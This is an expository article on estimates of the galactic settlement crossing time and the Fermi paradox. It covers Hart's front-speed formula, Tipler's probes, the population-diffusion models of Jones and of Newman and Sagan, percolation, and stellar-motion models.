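# How long it would take to settle the Milky Way

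## Hart's estimate and the basic calculation

The Milky Way is a disc of 100 to 300 billion stars. It is about 100,000 light-years across (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year) and at least 10 billion years old. If a civilization sends ships to nearby stars, and the settlements there grow and send out ships of their own, the settled region spreads from star to star as a settlement wave. The outer edge of the wave is its front, and the crossing time is how long the front takes to get from one side of the galaxy to the other. Estimates of the crossing time are often between 1 million and 50 million years, though some published models give less than a million years and others give more than the age of the galaxy.

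Interest in how long settlement would take comes largely from the Fermi paradox, the tension between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the lack of any sign of them. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, but the argument that now carries his name is mostly the later work of Michael Hart and Frank Tipler. According to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, the misattribution seems to have started in 1977, when the physicist David Stephenson used the phrase "Fermi paradox" in a paper citing Hart.

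*A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos 2013) lists the four premises the argument needs: (1) ours is not the only technological civilization in the galaxy; (2) it is typical, and in particular not the first; (3) interstellar travel is not too hard for civilizations slightly ahead of ours, and some of them have set out to settle the galaxy; and (4) settling the galaxy takes a small fraction of its age, less than a few hundred million years. Anyone who accepts all four should expect to find visitors here. The crossing time bears only on the fourth premise, which would still hold if an estimate of five million years were ten times too low.

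### The front-speed formula

A settlement wave moves in hops. A ship crosses from a settled star to a new one, the settlers build up their numbers and industry, and after a pause they launch a ship themselves. One hop therefore costs the voyage plus the pause, and in that time the front advances by one hop length:

> front speed = hop length / (hop length / ship speed + pause)
>
> crossing time = distance / front speed

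Prantzos uses the same relation the other way round, to find the ship speed that a given front speed would require.

If ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) and each hop covers 10 light-years, a voyage lasts 100 years. If each new settlement then waits 400 years before its first launch, a hop takes 500 years in total, so the settlement front moves at 0.02c and crosses 100,000 light-years in 5 million years. With a wait of 5,000 years, a hop takes 5,100 years, the front moves at just under 0.002c, and the crossing takes about 51 million years.

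| Ship speed | Pause | Front speed | Crossing time (10-light-year hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | none | 0.1c | 1 million years |
| 0.1c | 100 years | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 0.1c | 400 years | 0.02c | 5 million years |
| 0.1c | 5,000 years | 0.00196c | 51 million years |
| 0.5c | 5,000 years | 0.00199c | 50.2 million years |

A crossing in 10-light-year hops takes 10,000 hops, with a pause after each. At 0.1c, the travel takes a million years in total however long the pauses are, and the pauses account for the rest of the crossing time. This is why ships five times faster save less than a million years in the last row. Longer hops save more time because they reduce the number of pauses. With 20-light-year hops and the same 5,000-year pause, the crossing at 0.1c takes 26 million years.

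The 400-year and 5,000-year cases bracket an often-quoted range of 5 to 50 million years. A Medley of Potpourri's *Fermi paradox* (2018), a general introduction, gives the range without a hop length or pause. The range probably comes from Crawford (2000), *Searching for Extraterrestrials*, a *Scientific American* article, but the attribution is not secure. The article's abstract has no figures, only the remark that colonizing a galaxy is quick in cosmic terms. Moore (2011) describes Ian Crawford's scenario, in which a ship traveling at a tenth of light speed plants a colony, which grows until it can launch a ship of its own. Moore's own assumptions make each cycle 1,000 to 2,000 years long and give a total of 20 million years, the same as ten thousand hops of 2,000 years. The method is therefore Crawford's, and the two end points very likely are too.

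Distance matters as well as speed. Prantzos starts the wave near the galactic centre, so the front only has to cover the radius of the disc, about 39,000 light-years. This takes 400,000 years, 4 million years and 40 million years at front speeds of 0.1c, 0.01c and 0.001c. The ships go only to stars with habitable planets, which Prantzos puts 31 light-years apart on average. At a ship speed of 0.15c a voyage takes 206 years, and the three front speeds then correspond to pauses of 103, 2,900 and 31,000 years. Even with pauses of 31,000 years, about six times the length of recorded history, the settlers cross the galaxy in 40 million years. Some of the disagreement between published figures comes only from the distance chosen. Earthguide's *Interstellar Travel*, a teaching page, assumes 10-light-year hops at 0.1c with 100-year pauses. It reports one million years, half the figure in the table,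 because it takes the galaxy to be 50,000 light-years wide.

Settlers could reach the galaxy's hundreds of billions of stars because no single ship would have to visit them all. *Colonization of the Milky Way*, a set of University of Maryland teaching notes, compares the difficulty of visiting so many stars to the problem of Santa Claus, who could fly round the world in a night but could not stop at every house. If every settled world sends out one ship per 100,000 years, the number of settled worlds doubles each time and would reach about 10³⁰ after 10 million years, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe. Long before that, the settlements would run into one another, so the travel time from one star to the next limits how fast settlement spreads. In Prantzos's model, each settled planet has to launch only 1.1 to 1.2 ships to keep the front moving at a steady speed.

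The formula assumes that targets are evenly spaced along a straight line and that settlements never fail. Some authors include a factor of one half to account for ships that zigzag. The limited range of ships and the motion of the stars are harder to represent with a single factor.

### Hart's argument from Fact A

*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart 1975) uses the calculation to argue that ours is probably the first civilization in the galaxy. Hart starts from an observation labeled Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." Past visits are compatible with Fact A, as long as nobody stayed. Hart sorts the alternative explanations for Fact A into four groups: space travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time to arrive, or they came but we do not see them today. If all four fail, the remaining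 explanation is that extraterrestrials do not exist.

Hart argues that interstellar travel is feasible in ships moving at 0.1c. Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would then be 88 years away. To make such long trips possible, Hart suggests suspended animation, longer lifespans, or ships on which several generations live and die before arrival. Hart bases the choice of speed on a fuel calculation. A ship of mass M moving at 0.1c has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc², and Hart assumes that a third of this energy goes into moving the ship. Setting the two equal gives F = 2.14M, so the ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. But the ship also has to slow down, and it must first accelerate the fuel it will use for braking. The factor of 3.14 therefore applies twice, which makes about 9.9. The ship leaves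 home carrying roughly nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart considers modest. At 0.09c, it needs only 6.5 times its weight. The calculation shows that hydrogen holds enough energy for the trip, but not whether anyone can build an engine that turns a third of that energy into motion.

To judge whether others have had time to arrive, Hart asks how long our own descendants would need to reach a given planet. In his scenario, they send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each colony can then send expeditions of its own. Without pauses between trips, the settled region is a sphere whose radius grows at 0.1c, and its edge passes through most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. In that time the edge travels 65,000 light-years, which is less than the full width of the disc because the expansion starts at the Sun, well inside the disc, and because Hart asks only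 about most of the galaxy.

If the pause is about as long as a voyage, the time roughly doubles to 1.3 million years, and Hart then uses a round figure of 2 million. William Newman and Carl Sagan later accused Hart of confusing the speed of the ships with the speed of the settlement front, but the doubling shows that he did allow for a pause, though a very short one. For a 10-light-year voyage, the pause is a century, in which the settlers have to go from landing on a new world to launching starships from it.

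Hart then divides the age of the galaxy, about 10 billion years, into units of 2 million years, which gives about 5,000 units. If other civilizations exist and have merely not had time to get here, the first species with the means and the wish to travel took around 5,000 units to appear, and the second, ours, appeared less than one unit later. Hart regards this as possible in theory but a remarkable coincidence.

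The argument still works if the crossing takes much longer than 2 million years. With a crossing time of 51 million years, the galaxy is about 200 crossing times old, and the chance of the coincidence is still something like one in 200, if civilizations are equally likely to arise at any time. (They probably are not, since early stars had less of the heavy elements that rocky planets need.) The argument becomes weak only with much slower ships. At 30 kilometres per second, about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, the crossing would take a billion years, according to the University of Maryland notes. The galaxy would then be only about ten crossing times old, and it would be reasonable to suggest that the settlers are still on their way.

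The same comparison applies to the claim that visitors have already been here. A first visit within the last 5,000 years would fall in the latest four-hundredth of a single 2-million-year unit, an even less likely coincidence than the previous one. A visit 50 million years ago would involve no such coincidence, but anyone proposing it would have to explain, in terms of motive, why nobody else has come and stayed since.

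### Motives, and whether there is a paradox

Most proposed explanations of Fact A concern what extraterrestrials want or do to themselves. Perhaps they prefer spiritual contemplation to travel, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart gives the same reply to all of these. Contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega did not come here in 600,000 BC, but it would also have to explain why their descendants did not come a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that, and why no civilization around any other star came either. An explanation based on motive is enough only if it holds for every civilization at every time, so one that works in 90 percent of cases still leaves Fact A unexplained.

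The underlying mistake is to treat a whole species as if it had one mind, which the astronomer Jason Wright calls the "monocultural fallacy", according to Scientific American's *Alone in a Crowded Milky Way*. This is a good point, but its strength depends on how many civilizations there are. It is very hard to believe that 10,000 independent civilizations all stayed at home, but easy to believe that three did. Hart more or less grants this when he allows that one or two civilizations may have destroyed themselves. Prantzos treats the paradox as strong only above an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 100 civilizations. The reply also fails against a cause that all civilizations share, such as travel that takes more resources than any society finds worthwhile. Hart would count that as a physical explanation, and the main answer to it is the fuel calculation.

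Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, attacks the logical form of the argument. The argument is that if extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we have probably observed them; and we have not, so they do not exist. This would be valid without the word "probably", but something probable can still fail to happen, so the conclusion does not follow and Fact A yields no formal paradox. Freitas adds that probability theory cannot repair the argument, because nobody has statistics on extraterrestrials and any numbers used would be assumptions.

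Freitas is right about the logic, but his point weakens Hart's argument less than the title of his paper suggests. Hart concludes that Fact A is strong evidence, not proof. The absence of visitors can count against their existence without contradicting it. How strongly it counts depends on how likely they would be to have arrived if they existed, which depends partly on the crossing time.

Freitas's other objection is that little of the Solar System had been searched. In 1985, more than 99.999 percent of the space around the Sun and 99.96 percent of the solid surface in the Solar System were unexplored for objects of 1 to 10 metres. This barely weakens Fact A as Hart stated it, because a settled population on Earth would be hard to miss. However, a silent machine in the asteroid belt could have gone unnoticed.

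### Tipler's probes

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, brought machines into the argument in *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980). He proposed self-replicating probes that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves from local material, which then travel on. The approach is attractive because the builders need to pay for only a few probes, enough for one to succeed in copying itself in another system. Its copies then reach the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species", as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026). Tipler put the initial investment below the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years.

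Tipler's crossing time, as quoted on Quotewise, is "less than 300 million years". It is far longer than Hart's because the ships are far slower. Tipler wanted to rely on rockets like those of the time. In another passage on Quotewise, they travel at 0.0003c, or 90 kilometres per second, and take 10,000 to 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars. At that speed, crossing 100,000 light-years takes about 330 million years, so travel accounts for nearly all of Tipler's figure.

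Later accounts often give different times. The article in Scientific American gives "a few million years" for Tipler's probes to spread throughout the galaxy, and Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* gives 300,000 to 20 million years for Hart and Tipler together. Even 20 million years is too short for the ships Tipler described, because crossing the disc in that time requires a front speed of 0.005c, about seventeen times faster than they could fly.

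Faster probes shorten the time. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) assumes that probes travel at 0.01c in hops of 100 light-years and take 1,000 years to make copies. Each voyage lasts 10,000 years, so copying adds only a tenth to each hop, and the front moves at ten elevenths of the probe speed. The paper estimates that the whole exploration would take around 10 million years.

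Hart's 1975 paper is about settlers whose colonies send out further expeditions. It mentions robots once, among the highly speculative ideas, as a possible crew for a ship carrying frozen embryos. Hart still often gets credit for the probes. Centauri Dreams, for example, describes him as amplifying "the probe concept" in 1975. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, correctly says that Tipler replaced Hart's humanoid colonizers with machines to avoid the colonizers' cost and fragility. The distinction affects the pause, since a colony has to grow into a society that can build starships, while a probe only has to copy itself.

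The version of the calculation without pauses is still in use fifty years after Hart. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that a civilization with self-running industry in space would spread quietly, using small probes. Ivliev divides 100,000 light-years by 0.01c to get a crossing time of about 10 million years, or 1 million years at 0.1c, and adds that even with pessimistic launch schedules and high failure rates, the time stays at least a thousand times shorter than the age of the galaxy. The front-speed formula does not support this. At 0.01c a 10-light-year hop takes 1,000 years, and with a 5,000-year pause after each hop the crossing takes 60 million years, about 170 times shorter than 10 billion years. Others would still have had ample time to arrive.

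## Population models by Jones and by Newman and Sagan

The front-speed formula does not determine how long the pause should be. In the 1970s Eric Jones, of the Los Alamos laboratory, and William Newman and Carl Sagan, of Cornell University, tried to calculate it from population growth. A settlement starts with a shipload of people and needs many more before it can build starships, so the pause depends on how fast the settlers multiply and how many of them leave. Jones concluded that the crossing would take tens of millions of years. Newman and Sagan calculated a much slower front, which would take tens of billions of years to cross the galaxy.

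### Jones's simulations

Jones used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws part of the setup at random. The program placed possible settlement sites randomly in a test volume of space, then applied fixed rules. Each settlement's population grows by a constant percentage while it is small and levels off as it nears the most its system can support. Once the population passes a threshold, a fixed fraction of the people emigrate each year. Their ships go alternately to the two nearest sites that are still below the threshold.

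Jones describes the model in a chapter of Zuckerman's collection *Extraterrestrials*, which draws on his 1976 and 1981 papers. The ships fly at 0.1c and have a range of 22 parsecs, ten times the average distance between sites. Jones tried growth rates from about 0.001 to 1 percent per year, with one person in 10,000, one in a million or one in 100 million emigrating each year. Newman, who was on the other side of the dispute, found a formula that fits the results well:

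> pause = ln(2 × growth rate / emigration rate) / growth rate
>
> front speed = 0.7 × distance between sites / (voyage time + pause)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is the earlier one for front speed, with a calculated pause and a factor of 0.7 because ships rarely fly straight outward. Jones thought the most likely values were a growth rate of 0.1 percent and an emigration rate of one in 10,000. With these values, the pause lasts about 3,000 years and the voyage takes 72. The front moves at 0.0005 parsecs per year, or 1.6 percent of ship speed, and crosses the galaxy in 60 million years.

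If emigration is 10,000 times rarer, the pause only quadruples, to about 12,000 years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a small start. Jones puts the crossing time in that case at no more than 300 million years. The growth rate matters far more, since halving it nearly doubles the pause. Ship range hardly matters unless it is close to the distance between sites. The first few settlements can then have no new site within reach, and the wave dies out. According to the abstract of Jones's conference paper *Estimates of expansion time scales*, only extreme assumptions about growth, emigration or range can slow or stop the expansion.

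Jones's earlier papers, from 1976 and 1978, gave shorter settlement times. In a short Los Alamos paper, Jones cites them for a time of 10 to 20 million years to fill the galaxy. Newman and Sagan describe the settlement front in both papers as moving at about 10 percent of ship speed, which gives 10 million years for ships at 0.1c. Some accounts of the 1978 paper give 6 percent instead, which puts the front at 0.006c and the crossing time at about 17 million years, also within Jones's range.

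Heppenheimer (1979), in *Toward Distant Suns*, reports two of the cases in the 1978 paper, both with a growth rate of 0.5 percent. In the faster one, settlers start building ships when their system is only 1 percent full, and they emigrate at the rate the English left for North America in the eighteenth century, about 0.03 percent of the population per year. The settlement front moves at 16 percent of ship speed and crosses the galaxy in 6 million years with ships at 0.1c. In the slower one, settlers wait until their system is half full, and emigration is a millionth of the growth rate. The front moves at 1.5 percent of ship speed. For ships at 0.05c, Heppenheimer gives a crossing time of 90 million years, although a front at that speed would need 133 million years to cover 100,000 light-years.

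The growth rate accounts for most of the difference between the estimate of 10 to 20 million years and the later estimate of 60 million. With 0.5 percent growth and 0.03 percent emigration, Newman's formula gives a crossing time of about 15 million years.

Jones thought 0.1 percent was cautious because he believed humanity had grown faster than that since the invention of agriculture. He gives a rate of 0.4 percent per year for 8000 BC to AD 1. This must be a mistake, since it would have multiplied the population about 80 trillion times. A tenth of that rate would give a believable 25-fold increase. Newman and Sagan, citing the same demographer, give 0.06 percent for the centuries before 1750. Using that rate would raise Jones's estimate from 60 million years to about 80 million. A world average is a poor guide in any case, because most people in the past lived in places that were already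 about as full as farming allowed. The model needs the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room, which could be much higher.

### Newman and Sagan's diffusion model

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, a report that they published in the journal *Icarus* in 1981, treat settlement as diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water. They explain it with a drunkard on a street of evenly spaced lampposts. The drunkard staggers from one lamppost to the next and is equally likely to go left or right each time. The chance of finding him at a given lamppost is therefore half the chance that he was just at the one on its left, plus half the chance that he was just at the one on its right. Over many small steps, this rule becomes the diffusion equation:

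> ∂p/∂t = D ∂²p/∂x²

Here p is the density of people at position x and time t. The diffusion coefficient D is the square of the step length divided by twice the time per step. Biologists have used the equation successfully to model the spread of muskrats across central Europe after their introduction in 1905. A random walker often doubles back, so its typical distance from the start grows only as the square root of time. Diffusion alone therefore gives no steady front speed.

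Newman and Sagan then add population growth. They use the logistic law, in which a population grows at a rate g while it is small and stops growing at the capacity P of its environment:

> ∂p/∂t = g p (1 − p/P) + D ∂²p/∂x²

In 1937 Ronald Fisher, and independently Andrey Kolmogorov and two colleagues, showed that this equation has a solution in which a front of fixed shape advances at a constant speed. The speed comes from the thin leading edge of the front, where p is so small that growth is simply g p. Suppose that the density there falls off as e^(−b(x − vt)), where v is the front speed and b describes how steep the edge is. Putting this into the equation gives vb = g + Db², or v = g/b + Db. The lowest possible speed occurs at b = √(g/D) and is

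> v = 2√(Dg)

Kolmogorov's group proved that a population with a sharp initial boundary eventually spreads at this lowest speed. Newman and Sagan also make people more likely to emigrate from crowded places, which lowers the factor of 2 to about 0.7 or 0.45, depending on how strongly crowding affects emigration. The speed is still proportional to the same square root, and they use a factor of about 1 in their estimates.

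Newman and Sagan use a growth rate of 10⁻⁴ (0.01 percent) per year, an emigration rate of 10⁻⁸ per year, and a squared hop length of 10 square parsecs, which makes a hop about 3.2 parsecs. In three dimensions, the diffusion coefficient D is the emigration rate times the squared hop length, divided by 6, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ square parsecs per year. Multiplying D by the growth rate and taking the square root gives a settlement front speed of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ parsecs per year, or roughly 1 kilometre per second, which is slower than the Voyager spacecraft. At that speed the front would need more than 20 billion years to cross the galaxy, far longer than the galaxy has existed.

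Newman and Sagan's best-known figure, 30 million years, is the time settlers from the nearest other civilization would take to reach Earth, so it is not comparable to Jones's results, although it looks much closer to them. They assume that a new civilization arises somewhere in the galaxy every ten years. If each lasts 33 million years, 3.3 million of them exist at any time, and the nearest is about 42 parsecs away. Their report gives 64 parsecs, which does not match its own formula. The settlement front covers 42 parsecs in 33 million years, so a civilization has to last at least that long for its settlers to have arrived.

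This explains Fact A only if practically no civilization keeps settling for that long. At the assumed birth rate, more than a hundred civilizations would have arisen within 42 parsecs of the Sun in the last billion years, and a single one that kept settling would have been enough to reach the Sun. Newman and Sagan reply that civilizations older than about a million years would probably have lost interest in colonies, because their motives may have changed "utterly". Hart's objection to explanations based on motive applies here too, since this one has to hold for every such civilization.

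Newman and Sagan also consider zero population growth, which raises their estimate from 30 million years to 13 billion. The same number of people then spread over more and more worlds, and since thinly populated worlds send out fewer emigrants, the front keeps slowing. In the case they calculate, the radius of the settled region grows with the eighth root of time, so reaching twice the radius takes 256 times as long. "Zero growth" here means that the total population never rises, even when settlers reach an empty planet, so any growth on a new world has to be offset by a decline elsewhere. A civilization that merely keeps its home planet's population stable would not behave like this.

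### Why the two models disagree

Newman's formula for Jones's simulations makes it possible to run both models on both sets of inputs. These are the crossing times for a galaxy 30,000 parsecs wide:

| Inputs | Jones's model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's (growth 10⁻³, emigration 10⁻⁴, sites 2.2 parsecs apart) | 60 million years | 110 million years |
| Newman and Sagan's (growth 10⁻⁴, emigration 10⁻⁸, sites 3.2 parsecs apart) | 1.3 billion years | 23 billion years |

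The two models differ by less than a factor of two with Jones's inputs but by a factor of 17 with Newman and Sagan's, because the emigration rate affects them differently. In the diffusion model, the front speed depends on the square root of the emigration rate, so emigration 10,000 times rarer makes the front 100 times slower. In Jones's model, the speed depends only logarithmically on the emigration rate, so it falls much less.

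Jones argues in Zuckerman's collection that the diffusion equation does not apply when emigration is this rare. The equation approximates many small steps, and it works only if the density changes little over one step. With Newman and Sagan's values, the density at the front changes over about a hundredth of a step, or 0.03 parsecs, although the nearest settlements are 3 parsecs apart. This objection seems decisive to me.

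In a model with separate stars, settlers would take about 1.3 billion years to cross the galaxy, well below its age, even if their population grew slowly and they rarely emigrated.

Newman and Sagan instead attribute the disagreement to which worlds send out settlers. In their model, only worlds near the frontier do, so the supply of colonists grows with the surface area of the settled sphere, and the sphere's radius increases at a steady rate. In Jones's model, they write, every full world keeps sending colonists, so the front should accelerate exponentially. That description does not fit the model in Jones's chapter, where the front moves at a steady speed. Ships in that model can fly no farther than 22 parsecs, so worlds deep in the interior have no open sites within reach.

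The rest of the gap comes from the models' inputs, for which both sides have little evidence. Newman and Sagan's emigration rate is roughly equivalent to launching one ship with 10,000 people from Earth every century. They argue that such a ship might cost more than the planet's yearly output. Jones calls the rate a gross underestimate and points to Ireland, where 1 percent of the population left each year at times in the nineteenth century. But an Atlantic crossing is a weak precedent for a voyage that lasts a lifetime, and Jones concedes that emigration would be very low, or zero, if a passage cost more than a few years of labour. As long as some ships leave, though, the exact emigration rate makes little difference in his model, so the disagreement over the growth rate is more important.

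### Does settlement depend on population growth?

Newman and Sagan's case for slow growth starts from a calculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. If humanity kept growing at 2 percent per year and settled space at the speed of light, after 500 years every habitable planet within 50 parsecs would be as crowded as Earth. Growth would then have to slow, because settlers could not reach new planets fast enough. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) repeats the calculation with today's lower growth rates and finds that humanity would reach this limit between the years 2900 and 3400. With growth rates projected for 2100, the date ranges from about 2500 to never.

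Newman and Sagan conclude that any lasting civilization must control its population strictly. They add that people who had conquered ageing would need even stricter control, and might be too attached to their long lives to risk a voyage. But von Hoerner's limit applies to the total population, so it does not prevent a few thousand people on an empty planet from multiplying quickly until the planet is full. In Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*, Jason Wright similarly distinguishes growth within one settlement from growth in the number of settlements, and says that a network of small, stable settlements could still expand rapidly.

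Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, also reject the idea that crowding has to drive settlement. They argue that starships could never carry enough people to relieve an overcrowded planet, and that anyone who left to escape crowding would probably spend the rest of their life on a ship. The first Europeans to settle the Americas and Australia were a tiny share of Europe's population, and they went for social and political reasons once the ships existed. The paper's argument requires only that each settlement launch one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason. Wright and colleagues find that even at 30 kilometres per second, settlers would fill the galaxy in at most 100 million to a billion years, partly because the stars themselves move.

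In *Where Are They* (1985), Jones expects the settlers to be the few people who never lose their need for adventure. He uses population growth in his simulations mainly to determine when a settlement is large enough to build ships. Ten thousand founders growing at 0.1 percent per year need about 11,500 years to become a billion people, and at 0.01 percent they need about 115,000 years. If starships require an economy of a billion people, slow growth delays the settlement front even when nobody feels crowded. The delay is much shorter if a million people or a workforce of machines can build them.

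In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questions whether the typical settlement matters at all. He assumes that settlers differ in what they want, that settlements make their own decisions, and that an empty site belongs to whoever gets there first. If settlements at the leading edge each produce more than one successful new settlement on average, some of them could launch earlier with fewer ships, or fly farther and lose more ships on the way, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. At that point, each settlement at the edge has exactly one successor on average, and the front moves at the highest average speed that settlers can sustain.

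If Hanson is right, slow-growing settlements fall behind the front without slowing it, so an average growth rate like Newman and Sagan's is the wrong one to use for estimating the front's speed. The argument does not give a crossing time, because the highest sustainable speed still depends on technology and on how quickly a new settlement can gather resources. It also holds only if the settlers vary enough, and have enough time, for the fastest to take the lead.

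Sagan and Newman made their own selection argument in 1983, which Hanson quotes. They argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves once their weapons are powerful enough, so only those least inclined to conquer the galaxy last long enough to settle much of it. This may be true of conquest, but settling an empty planet requires no aggression, so a peaceful society could do it as quickly as a warlike one.

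Differences between settlements can also slow expansion. In Bainbridge's *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), cultures change at random as they spread. The resulting civilizations are irregular in shape, expand more slowly than other models predict, and leave habitable worlds unsettled close to home. Hanson cites the simulation as evidence that selection among settlers appears even over fairly short interstellar distances. His own model also allows for untouched systems like ours behind the front, because settlers hurrying to keep up with it have little reason to return to systems they missed.

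## Models with moving stars and failed settlements

In the models of Jones and of Newman and Sagan, every settlement eventually sends out ships, and the stars stay where they are. But some settlements would probably fail or lose interest in space. The stars near the Sun also move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, much faster than the settlement front that Newman and Sagan calculated.

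### Settlements that never launch

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox: An Approach Based on Percolation Theory*, drops the first assumption. Percolation theory describes how a liquid seeps through porous rock, which it can cross only if enough pores connect. In Landis's model, ships have a maximum range, so each settlement has only a few suitable stars within reach. Because messages between stars take years, each settlement soon develops its own culture. This culture either sends ships to every unsettled star within reach, with probability P, or never sends any. No settlement takes over a star that others have settled.

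The outcome depends on whether P is above or below a critical value. Below it, every settled region stops growing after a finite number of settlements, with stay-at-home cultures all around its edge. Above it, settlement spreads without limit but leaves small gaps. Near the critical value, both the settled regions and the gaps can be of any size. On a cubic grid, where each star has six neighbours, the critical value is 0.311. Landis guesses that P is one in three and that each settlement can reach five suitable stars, which is the number of single, Sun-like stars within 30 light-years of us in a 1969 catalogue. If these guesses are right, P is close to the critical value, so the Earth could easily be in a large gap.

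The model avoids Hart's objection to explanations based on motive, because it lets many civilizations spread as much as they want. Only the settlements around our own gap have to refrain from launching. But nobody knows what P is. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov suggests that civilizations guided by artificial intelligence might see no rational reason to spread, which would make P low, while Ivliev argues that they would spread to preserve life and knowledge, which would make it high. P may also change as settlement spreads. If settlements tend to resemble their founders, those at the edge are more likely than average to launch, because they descend from a long line of settlements that did.

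A bigger weakness is that each settlement in the model decides only once whether to send out settlers. Landis acknowledges that the stars change places over about a million years, but argues that a civilization that has stayed at home for that long has probably become stable and will keep staying there. Hart would reply that its descendants could still decide to leave during the next million years.

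Hair and Hedman (2012), in *Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations*, tested whether such gaps would last. They used a cellular automaton, a grid on which fixed rules update every site at each step, and chose at random which sites a settlement reached. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) reports that the simulated ships flew at 0.01c and that the settlers covered about 500 light-years in 250,000 years. The front therefore moved at 0.002c, a fifth of the ship speed, although the article says about a quarter. The article estimates that settlers would cross the galaxy in less than 50 million years. This assumes that the front keeps its speed across the whole galaxy, which is 200 times as wide as the simulated distance.

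Most of the large gaps in these simulations eventually filled, and the largest that remained was about 30 light-years across. Hair and Hedman conclude that the Earth is very unlikely to be in a gap big enough to hide us, since we have been broadcasting radio for about a century. Filling the gaps also slows the front a little, because ships that go back to settle empty stars don't advance it.

### Stars that move

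Treating stars as fixed is reasonable if ships are much faster than the stars, but misleading if ships are slow. In a model with fixed stars, a settlement that has filled every star within range can't expand any further, but as Nautilus points out, a real settlement only has to wait for new stars to drift by. Supercluster gives the example of Scholz's Star, a red dwarf that passed 1.9 light-years from the Sun 70,000 years ago and is now 22 light-years away. It has moved at roughly 90 kilometres per second, as fast as the probes in Tipler's argument.

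*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) bases its model on this motion. The model has five inputs: the range of the ships, their speed, the pause between launches, the share of stars that settlers can use, and the average speed of the stars. Each settlement sends its ships to the unsettled, usable star with the shortest travel time, and every new settlement behaves like the first. The title refers to Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which settlers reach a planet that looks habitable but find that they cannot live there.

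If the stars stood still, the settlers would need enough usable stars within range to keep going. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues measure this with a single number:

> target density = 2.3 × usable share × (ship range / 10 light-years)³

The factor of 2.3 comes from the density of stars near the Sun. The target density is the average number of usable stars in a cube whose sides equal the ships' range. In a simulation that scattered up to 10,000 points in a box, nearly all the points could be reached from one another once this density exceeded 0.88. At that density, the fourth-nearest usable star is, on average, just within range. If the ships have a range of 10 light-years and every star is usable, the target density is 2.3, so settlement spreads freely. If only one star in ten is usable, the density falls to 0.23, and the ships need a range of about 16 light-years to raise it to 0.88.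 If one star in a hundred is usable, they need about 34 light-years.

Below the threshold, a front among fixed stars would stall. Among moving stars, a settlement with no target waits for one to come within range. At a range of 10 light-years, the average wait is about 14,000 years if every star is usable and 140,000 years if one in ten is. The model combines this wait with the time it takes to build a ship:

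> chance of a target ahead = 1 − e^(−1.05 × target density)
>
> average pause = chance × building time + (1 − chance) × wait

Using the average pause in the front-speed formula, with voyages that average three-quarters of the ship's range, gives the crossing time. These are the results for ships at 0.01c and a building time of 100 years:

| Usable stars | Ship range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
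| All | 10 light-years | 28 million years |
| Half | 10 light-years | 120 million years |
| One in ten | 10 light-years | 300 million years |
| One in ten | 16 light-years | 180 million years |
| One in ten | 20 light-years | 45 million years |

If every settlement always had a target 10 light-years away, the crossing would take 11 million years. Even with every star usable, about one settlement in eleven at the front has no free star ahead of it, and their long waits more than double the crossing time. The table also shows that the change at the threshold is gradual. At a range of 16 light-years with one star in ten usable, nearly all the stars are connected, but more than a third of the settlements at the front still have to wait.

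Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues checked the formula against simulations of 10,000 usable systems with ship speeds from 0.001c to 0.1c, and the simulated front speeds agreed well with the formula.

### Why slow ships do not stop the front

The 300 million years in the third row is the longest crossing time the model allows, and the fastest stars determine it. The fastest star in a group of 100 moves at about twice the average speed, and the fastest in a group of 100,000 at about 3.5 times the average, or roughly 100 kilometres per second. If that star has a settlement and is moving outward, it gets ahead of the front, and its settlers send ships to the stars they pass, leaving a cone-shaped wake of new settlements. At 100 kilometres per second, a three-thousandth of the speed of light, covering 100,000 light-years takes 300 million years. Slower ships, shorter ranges and fewer usable stars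 cannot make the crossing longer, provided that settlements last and can reach some of the stars that go by.

Newman and Sagan's front of 1 kilometre per second is therefore impossible in a galaxy with moving stars, because the settlers' own sun would carry them faster than that. In Quanta Magazine's *Galaxy Simulations Offer a New Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute says that he expects ships to spread civilizations more effectively than stars do, but that the mixing of stars could matter if long voyages are very hard. The table supports this view, since stellar motion sets the pace only when ships are slow or rarely have a target.

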